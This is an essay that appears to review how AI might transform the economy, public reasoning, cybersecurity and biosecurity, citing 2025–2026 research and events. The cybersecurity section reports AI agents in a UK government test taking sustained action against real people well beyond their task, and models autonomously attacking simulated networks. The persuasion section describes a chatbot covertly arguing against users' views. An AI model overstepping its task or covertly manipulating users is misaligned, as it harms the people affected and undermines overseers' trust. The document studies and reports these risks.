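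Another objection is that people will always have some work. Imas and colleagues find that coders and writers in a small market keep their jobs even when AI is slightly better than they are at everything, as long as they accept low enough pay. People may also prefer human teachers, nurses and baristas. But a job protects somebody's influence only if losing them would hurt their employer. A discussion with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast also raised the possibility that the human economy might become an ever smaller share of the whole, because people would spend part of their income on goods from automated firms, while machines would not buy coffee from human baristas.

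The objection that good AI could help people defend themselves is harder to answer. An AI adviser that served its user's interests could explain a complicated law or help a million people bargain together. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such AI "delegates". How much they would help depends on whether ordinary people get AI about as good as what the firms and governments they deal with have.

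The argument is persuasive about incentives but vague about timing. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much work AI must take over before people lose their influence, and they leave finding such thresholds to future research. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Interventions that this order favours

If the economy changes first, rules for AI agents of roughly human ability become useful long before superintelligence. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the institutions that markets with such agents will need as an open question for economists. Lawmakers will have to decide, for example, who pays when an agent signs a bad contract and whether an agent may own anything. Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025) describes one proposal, a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade with each other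 under controlled conditions. Its designers would have to choose how open to make it. A crash among the agents could spread from a fully open sandbox to the human economy, while a closed one would be safer but less useful.

Ways to spread the gains also become more valuable. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 measures and recommends starting with those that people are least likely to regret, above all a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with low earnings. Suppose the tax guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. If a worker's pay falls from $20,000 to $14,000, the payment rises from $2,000 to $5,000 and replaces half of the loss. Unemployment insurance would pay this worker nothing, so a negative income tax is better suited to an economy where wages fall before jobs disappear. But it would also pay nothing to a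 specialist whose salary fell from $60,000 to $42,000. The ranking deserves some caution because the researchers used an automated system of several AI agents to evaluate the measures.

Governments need to stay capable on this path because they will have to respond to one change after another. Forethought recommends helping liberal governments stay relevant and legitimate, and maintaining a healthy balance of power among people. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Without these figures, officials might see strong growth and not notice that humans are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder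 to get around a limit the more profit it costs them.

### What becomes easier to test, and what becomes harder to do

This order gives people time to learn from mistakes. Courts could settle disputes about agents while those agents were still no more capable than the people supervising them. Governments could try a negative income tax in one region first. The draft SAFE AI Act would probably come too late if AI research were automated in 2027, but in this order it could be in force for years before that happened. Few people now work on tools for checking an international agreement on AI development, and those tools would also have time to mature.

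Some of that experience may not carry over. Learning to supervise agents by checking their work doesn't teach a firm how to supervise agents whose work nobody can check. Growth could also use up the extra time, because firms that earn more from AI can buy more chips, which speed up AI research.

Slowing AI down would become harder. Today, a pause in AI research would leave most businesses almost untouched. Once businesses had replaced staff with agents and were counting on better ones every year, many would oppose a pause, and so might savers whose pensions held shares in AI companies. This could bring about Kokotajlo's economic version of the point of no return. The people who gain most may also be the best placed to defend their gains. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that Americans who use AI at work are more likely to already have good jobs.

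Public opinion could push the other way. Erdil and Barnett expect it to change profoundly once automation has displaced many workers, and think planners are wrong to assume it will stay the same until just before AI transforms the world. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Support for taxing or restricting AI may therefore grow along with the industry's power to resist, and which will grow faster is hard to predict.

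Legislators could reduce that risk by passing conditional rules before either side knows how much it stands to gain or lose. For example, a law might automatically raise taxes on AI profits once labour's share of national income fell below 55%. The tax would probably never rise in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, but it would rise before 2030 in their extreme one. The increase would not need a new vote in Congress, which AI companies might by then have far more money to lobby.

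## If AI first changes how people learn, decide and coordinate

On the path Forethought calls "epistemics first", AI becomes infrastructure before it can work independently. It runs in the background, as search engines and social media feeds do, and people build other things on top of it. AI increasingly determines what people see and trust, and officials, companies and journalists rely on knowledge AI has produced. When agents that can do long tasks alone arrive, people connect them to this infrastructure. By then, society already does much of its reasoning with AI.

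Forethought expects buggy experiments to come first, followed by applications that, like social media, change how people interact without much changing who holds power. Changes comparable to literacy or liberal democracy could follow. The process could start early because existing AI systems are already close to what is needed and it doesn't depend on building factories or robots first. People may also let their AI assistants choose and set up new tools for them, which would remove much of the usual delay in adoption.

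One argument for this order is that it would prepare people for the later changes. People who used the right systems would understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large groups could deliberate together and avoid blunders nobody wanted.

The three predictors that fit the order of AI's abilities so far only partly support this hope. Advice, news and debate are mostly text, and a company can update a chatbot overnight. But some of the abilities involved are much easier to check than others. A developer can find out within minutes whether a conversation changed somebody's mind. A forecast may take months to resolve, and nobody may ever learn whether a piece of advice was better than the alternative. So AI would probably become persuasive before it became wise, and the evidence from 2026 fits that.

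### Persuasion in open conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

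The researchers tested AI against the most persuasive of 1,154 ordinary people, chosen through a tournament, and against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
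| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

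AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false.

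In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. A single conversation therefore matters most shortly before a vote or a decision.

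Conversations with leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But participants in experiments like these are paid to give their attention, and a voter at home can leave the conversation at any time.

### Persuasion that people don't ask for

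In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a much subtler form of AI persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

They built a chatbot with the usual features, recruited registered voters from three American states, and paid them to use it for a month to build their trust in it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The control group used an ordinary chatbot throughout. The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation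 about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on that question could be zero. But on a combined three-question scale, the researchers detected a small covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

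The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's screen, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered it. Adjusting for this lack of exposure doubles the estimate to 0.068.

A fivefold difference remains, presumably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in each covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The third of users whose habits gave it the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

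Even with this restraint, users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wants to influence people secretly therefore faces a trade-off, because pushing harder makes the attempt easier to notice.

This is good evidence that a company can't shift public opinion much just by changing its chatbot's hidden instructions. It is weaker evidence about other methods, such as training a model to be more persuasive or feeding it biased sources. Even a small effect could decide a very close election. If half of all voters used the same assistant, a 1-point shift among them would be a half-point shift overall.

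The result also depends on how people use AI now. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting. A shortage of openings protected users in the experiment, but on the epistemics-first path people would bring far more of these questions to AI themselves, and that protection would disappear. An official who asks an AI for a briefing every morning is already using it in a way that is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one.

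### How good AI forecasts have become

Forecasting is the best-measured part of the judgement that Forethought hopes AI will improve. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The bots trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

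Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on a separate test. The human forecasts in that test date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with a snapshot of human forecasting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem.

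Another problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, that had clearly beaten that price, and 442 that had done worse. An AI could match superforecasters on these questions partly by staying close to an estimate that other people had already made.

The low price of AI forecasts may change decisions sooner than any further gain in their accuracy. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that the top-ranked bots in an autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 a question. At that price, a town council could afford a forecast on every agenda item.

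But the council would usually want to know what would happen if it chose one option over another. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best people.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already weak. If it is weak, the opposition wins the election 80% of the time and the following year is bad 70% of the time, whoever wins. If it is strong, these figures are 20% and 10%. A perfect forecaster would then put the chance of a bad year at 58% if the opposition wins and 22% if it loses, although the election result doesn't affect the economy.

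A forecaster can correct for this by adding conditions, such as the present state of the economy. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person, but an AI would only need more computing to handle them. Nobody has shown how well this works. The institute is testing it in Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

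According to Alexander, both AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This is a problem for anyone planning around the order of AI transformations, because a forecast of that order has to be fairly reliable to be useful to a funder.

AI forecasts are already good enough to use for ordinary questions, and the main obstacle is getting people to act on them. Alexander notes that politicians rarely take forecasts seriously, whoever makes them.

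### Deliberation and negotiation

There is much less evidence that AI can help groups agree. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system that would privately interview 3 to 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, and redraft a proposal until it had broad support. Forethought considers this fairly feasible. An AI mediator called the Habermas Machine did something similar in 2024, and participants benefited.

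Automated negotiation is harder because each side may have a reason to lie. Each would have an AI delegate that learned what they wanted, and a neutral AI mediator would hear both sides in confidence and look for a deal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £900 for something the seller would sell for as little as £700. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, but each may get a better price by lying to the mediator about their limit. No design can remove this temptation entirely without also losing many good deals. A mediator can only make lying less rewarding or make it hard to tell when a lie would help.

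High-stakes talks would also need security that is not possible today, and AI delegates that serve their users' interests instead of flattering them. Forethought suggests practising on questions such as office temperature. AI could help run a meeting now, but AI delegates that can negotiate a treaty seem several steps away.

### Better judgement or captured assistants

If these tools work and people use them, most later problems become easier. The United States and China might reach a deal on superintelligence while both still wanted a deal. Voters might see sooner why a slowdown could be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. An honest assistant could point out contradictions like the one Cotra found in the New York panelists' forecasts.

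Kokotajlo argues that persuasion tools could have the opposite effect, making public debate too tribal for anyone to deal with the risks of AI. That would weaken every later intervention, because laws, treaties and safety standards depend on people who can still be convinced by evidence from outside their own camp.

This argument doesn't depend on secrecy, so the weak effect of covert persuasion doesn't refute it. People might pick an assistant that shares their politics, much as they pick a newspaper, and then ask it what to think. Those conversations would be open, like the ones that moved opinion by 21 points. But rival persuaders would partly cancel each other out, and the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months. Lasting tribalism would probably require constant contact, which AI built into every feed and search box would provide. Neither experiment tested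 the effect of spending months with an assistant that reinforces its user's existing views.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everybody had equal access to the most persuasive AI, its makers could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. They also see possible benefits. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with richer rivals, and a stream of factual claims could leave people better informed if the claims were true.

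People could also lose trust in assistants that deserve it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their side made it less persuasive. Such warnings could protect people from a captured assistant, but here the warning made a misconception harder to correct.

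### Measuring which tools deserve trust

Forethought wants people to test which tools are trustworthy and promote those that are. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tests that compare AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. It also proposes tools that trace a claim to its origin, show how reliable a speaker has been on a subject, or flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading.

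Outsiders can check a chatbot for hidden persuasion because the persuasion has to appear in what it writes. Velez and colleagues suggest regularly giving chatbots the same prompts and checking whether the answers become more political. Basic income came up in 3.4% of ordinary conversations with their covert chatbot, so an auditor who held 100 of them would have had a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. But the chatbot argued for basic income when users opposed it and against it when they supported it. Its answers could have looked balanced on average, so auditors would need to pose as users with different opinions and histories.

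Good tools also need users. Businesses will pay for quicker negotiation and arbitration, but governments and the general public have weaker incentives, and expensive tools could help wealthy people first. Forethought suggests starting with bodies that already have the data and the legal authority. An American inspector general, for example, could use AI to check whether an agency had proper grounds for withholding documents. More ambitious systems would continuously compare what an institution tells the public with its internal records. Forethought illustrates the harm weak oversight can do with the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, which led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

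People have to start preparing for larger agreements before the tools are mature. Courts need to recognise an AI arbitrator's rulings, and people will want to see it settle small disputes fairly before they trust it with big ones. Diplomats will probably adopt such tools later than businesses, but the stakes in diplomacy may be higher, so Forethought thinks this niche deserves special attention.

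### When the wrong people coordinate

Tools that help people cooperate also help groups that work together against everyone else. Forethought mentions price-fixing, crime rings, coup plots, and AI companies that collude against the rest of society. Software that finds weaknesses in a constitution so that lawmakers can repair them could also help an aspiring autocrat exploit them.

The danger is greatest when the tools are confidential. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 10% chance of giving it away. Five plotters would keep the secret 59% of the time, but 50 would keep it only 0.5% of the time. A confidential AI go-between might let plotters test one another's loyalty before revealing anything. If this cut each person's chance of a leak to 1%, 50 plotters would keep the secret about 60% of the time. Coup plotters could then recruit many more people safely, long before AI could replace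 soldiers and officials.

Easier coordination would help large groups too. A small clique with clear shared interests often coordinates already, while millions of consumers or voters usually don't, so the public may have more to gain. Forethought concludes that speeding up some versions of these tools is good on balance, partly because somebody will build them anyway and may take less care. That last point is a good reason to influence the tools' design but a weaker reason to want them sooner.

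Forethought sees little potential for misuse in facilitation that is done openly. Confidential verification is the hard case. Rival governments may need it before they let anyone examine their data centres, but a cartel could also use it to check that its members keep to the agreed price. One possible safeguard is a system that keeps the evidence secret but checks only agreements whose terms are public.

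## If AI first changes attack and defence

Cybersecurity is the only candidate whose transformation is already visible. It does well on the predictors that fit AI's progress so far, because code is text, testers learn within minutes whether an attack has worked, and attackers and defenders can use a new tool the same day. In 2026, governments and AI companies also tried several interventions that had previously been mostly proposals.

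### From a weak test network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

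AISI also builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six and was the first to successfully attack a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

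AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

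The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A security team might have noticed the intruder and removed it within five hours. Still, the two models found routes that nobody had deliberately built in, at a price almost any criminal could afford.

OpenAI had anticipated this in its safety framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

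Testing such models has become risky. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing only around 1 October, after adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). So for several weeks, as OpenAI was releasing Astra, the British government had less evidence from such tests than usual.

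### Attacks outside the tests

In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-enabled attacks on advanced systems, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote that there was "a limited window" to strengthen defences (reported in Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

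Both warnings seem to have been about right. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Its description does not quantify the rise, and an agency that has started looking for AI in attacks will find more of it, but there is little doubt that AI-assisted attacks increased.

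So far, AI has changed the cost of attacks more than their nature, but that can still change who gets attacked. Suppose breaking into a small clinic takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time and brings in $2,000 on average, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the clinic becomes a target, although the attack is no cleverer than before. Ordinary precautions would still stop it, so the most useful intervention at this stage is getting small organisations to take the precautions that large ones already take. The NCSC's head expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and in *Cyber chief* the agency blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

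### Holding models back

The American government tried a blunter method. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026).

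Export controls are rules about which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. In this case they also took Anthropic's models off the American market, perhaps because a company that sells a model over the internet can hardly be sure that every user is American. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

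The withdrawal lasted 19 days, long enough to fix known flaws in a few widely used products but much too short to replace old equipment in a hospital. It also took the models away from defenders. But it showed that the government can act within days under powers it already has, whereas most of the draft SAFE AI Act would start only 18 months after it became law. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could quickly make American companies slow down, and the June episode is some evidence for that. But an export control doesn't obviously stop a company from using a model for its own research, and that use matters most if AI research is automated first.

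Companies have also held back abilities themselves. When OpenAI announced Astra's broad release in September, it at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Everyone else gets a model trained to refuse requests for those abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

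At a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who made ten attempts would get at least one answer about six times in ten if the attempts were independent. They aren't quite independent, because OpenAI monitors accounts and makes the model refuse more often for users it considers high-risk. Attackers can weaken that protection by buying resold access and moving between accounts that look harmless. Limited release therefore seems to delay attackers rather than stop them, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

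### Patching in a hurry

Defenders mostly respond by patching their software. AI can find flaws that have sat in old software for decades, and the NCSC, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, told organisations to prepare for a large number of fixes. Waiting to install a fix is dangerous because attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw, but installing fixes quickly also carries risks.

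Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026), the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of the kind of flaws AI has been finding.

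Some of this would happen even without carelessness. If one patch in 500 causes an outage, an organisation that installs 100 a year can expect an outage every five years. One that installs 1,000 a year can expect two a year, even if it tests each patch as well as before. An agency that skips some of the testing will do worse. Test systems and ways to undo a bad update are therefore worth more in this order than they used to be, and organisations have to pay for them before the number of patches rises.

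### Breaking codes

In July, Anthropic showed that its models could also find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Working with one researcher, Claude Mythos Preview effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000. The company also improved attacks on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use, so Anthropic published both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

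The discoveries that became public in December concern cryptography that people rely on now, and the companies handled them differently. They told the American government privately and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms built to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could one day break much of today's encryption. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

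A day later the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", out of criminals' reach. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies are withholding the methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates.

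Outsiders can't easily tell how bad the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Those are the two main families of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). The two accounts are compatible. Suppose the best known attack on some system needs 2^128 steps and a new one needs 2^108. The new attack needs about a millionth as many steps, which is still far more than anyone can carry out, but nobody would want to trust that system for another 20 years.

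Keeping the method secret gives defenders time, though perhaps not much. Two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third with comparable models probably can too, and it now knows there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research wouldn't keep adversaries from similar discoveries. Withholding the method is still sensible while most systems are exposed, but it can't be the main defence.

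The main defence is to switch to post-quantum algorithms, which governments were already standardising because they feared quantum computers. The new standards rest on different mathematics, which the December weaknesses do not affect. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing them. If AI had gained the same ability in 2010, the companies could have given the same private warning, but the government would have had no standard replacement to recommend.

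Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems cryptography depends on. That looks unlikely, but in the same week as the NSA's advice, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic described no practical break but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An organisation that rushes and builds in the new algorithms as rigidly as the old ones may have to repeat the whole replacement. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* therefore recommends carrying out this replacement in a way that makes the next one easy.

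### The adaptation buffer

Private warnings, limited releases and withheld methods all use the time between when a leading system gains an ability and when that ability becomes cheap and common. The Institute for Progress calls this period the "adaptation buffer". During it, people can build the tools and pass the rules that will determine how well things go once everybody has the ability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the comparison used 70 tests of narrow skills and that the gap is somewhat longer for long simulated attacks.

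Open models' lag in months fell partly because AI is improving faster. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a model five and a half months behind can do tasks a little under half as long. Open models may therefore be no closer to the leaders in ability than before, but defenders have fewer months to patch and replace equipment, which still takes as long as it did.

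The length also depends on what counts as having the ability. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, as TechInformed reported, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. An open model that nearly always succeeds will take longer. American and British testers rated K3 significantly below the latest leading models on cyber tests, according to CAISI (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models with similar skills should appear between January and April 2027, though those that match its attacks on whole networks may take somewhat longer.

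Replacing cryptography is much slower. The table compares organisations' planned completion dates with two assumed buffers, counting from 1 December 2026. One buffer is seven months, the upper end of AISI's range, and the other is 24 months, in case codebreaking is harder to copy than hacking.

| Who is moving | Planned finish | Time needed | Exposed after a 7-month buffer | Exposed after a 24-month buffer |
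|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | June 2027 | 7 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| Google | End of 2029 | 37 months | 30 months | 13 months |
| US federal agencies; highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 | 49 months | 42 months | 25 months |

The longer buffer is probably closer to the truth. AISI measured hacking skills, and the December discoveries came from models that neither company had released. A weakness also isn't necessarily a usable attack. Even so, the government dates leave a gap of about two years. The American gap would have been seven years under the old federal deadline of 2035, which an executive order brought forward earlier in 2026. Britain has not changed its timetable since the discovery.

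An average finishing date also hides how uneven the work is. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. The rest includes equipment that nobody can update. Some equipment that organisations buy today may also be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). An American rule addresses this problem by requiring new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

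For secrets that must last, the buffer may already be too short. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can. Under a test devised by the mathematician Michele Mosca, some data will leak if the years it must stay secret plus the years the replacement will take exceed the years until somebody can break the old system. For example, medical records might have to stay private for five years, with a three-year replacement and a two-year buffer. The last records sent under the old system would need protection until year eight, but attackers could break that system from year two. Finishing the replacement in one year would protect everything sent after that, but records that an adversary copied this week would still be readable for three of their five years. An organisation should therefore move its longest-lived secrets first, even if other systems are easier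 to move.

### Later choices that depend on cybersecurity

If AI changes attack and defence first, several plans for the other orders become harder to carry out. A pause that relies on an American lead works only if China can't steal the leading models, and better attackers make theft easier. Companies would have to secure their models before they slowed down. Agreements that need confidential checks of a rival's data centres would also be at risk, because inspectors must rely on chips and software to report accurately. If AI gets good at breaking such systems years before it gets good at proving them secure, governments will have less reason to trust the verification tools during the period when they most want to use them.

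This order could also help people prepare for an intelligence explosion. The December disclosures gave companies and two governments practice at sharing a dangerous but manageable discovery, which they might have to do within days in an intelligence explosion. However, they practised almost entirely in private, and a few people at two companies and some security agencies decided what everybody else would know. That secrecy was probably right for a flaw in encryption, but it would be worrying if the habit carried over to a company that had just automated its own research, because outsiders' ignorance is much of the danger there.

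### Biology

A software fix costs almost nothing to copy and can reach a billion phones overnight, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends different strategies for cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same abilities and can both deploy them quickly, so speeding up defence may be enough. But parts of biology seem to favour the attacker, who might use AI to design a deadly and very contagious virus.

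Defences against pandemics exist or are on the way, including vaccine platforms that scientists can adapt to a new disease and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs in the air. But they are slow to deploy compared with how fast the worst pandemics can spread. If nobody changed their behaviour, an outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would pass 100 million cases in 20 weeks. The fastest vaccine so far took nine months.

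A buffer of four to seven months helps much less against biological attacks. It is long enough to distribute protective equipment and start testing sewage for new pathogens, but not to refit the ventilation of every school. The Institute suggests that worrying results from early versions of a model should trigger the first two measures. Defence has to rely more on restricting access, because that is the main way to lengthen the buffer. Restrictions can also apply to the physical materials needed to make a virus, a point of control that cybersecurity lacks. Companies that synthesise DNA to order can screen the sequences and check who the customer is.

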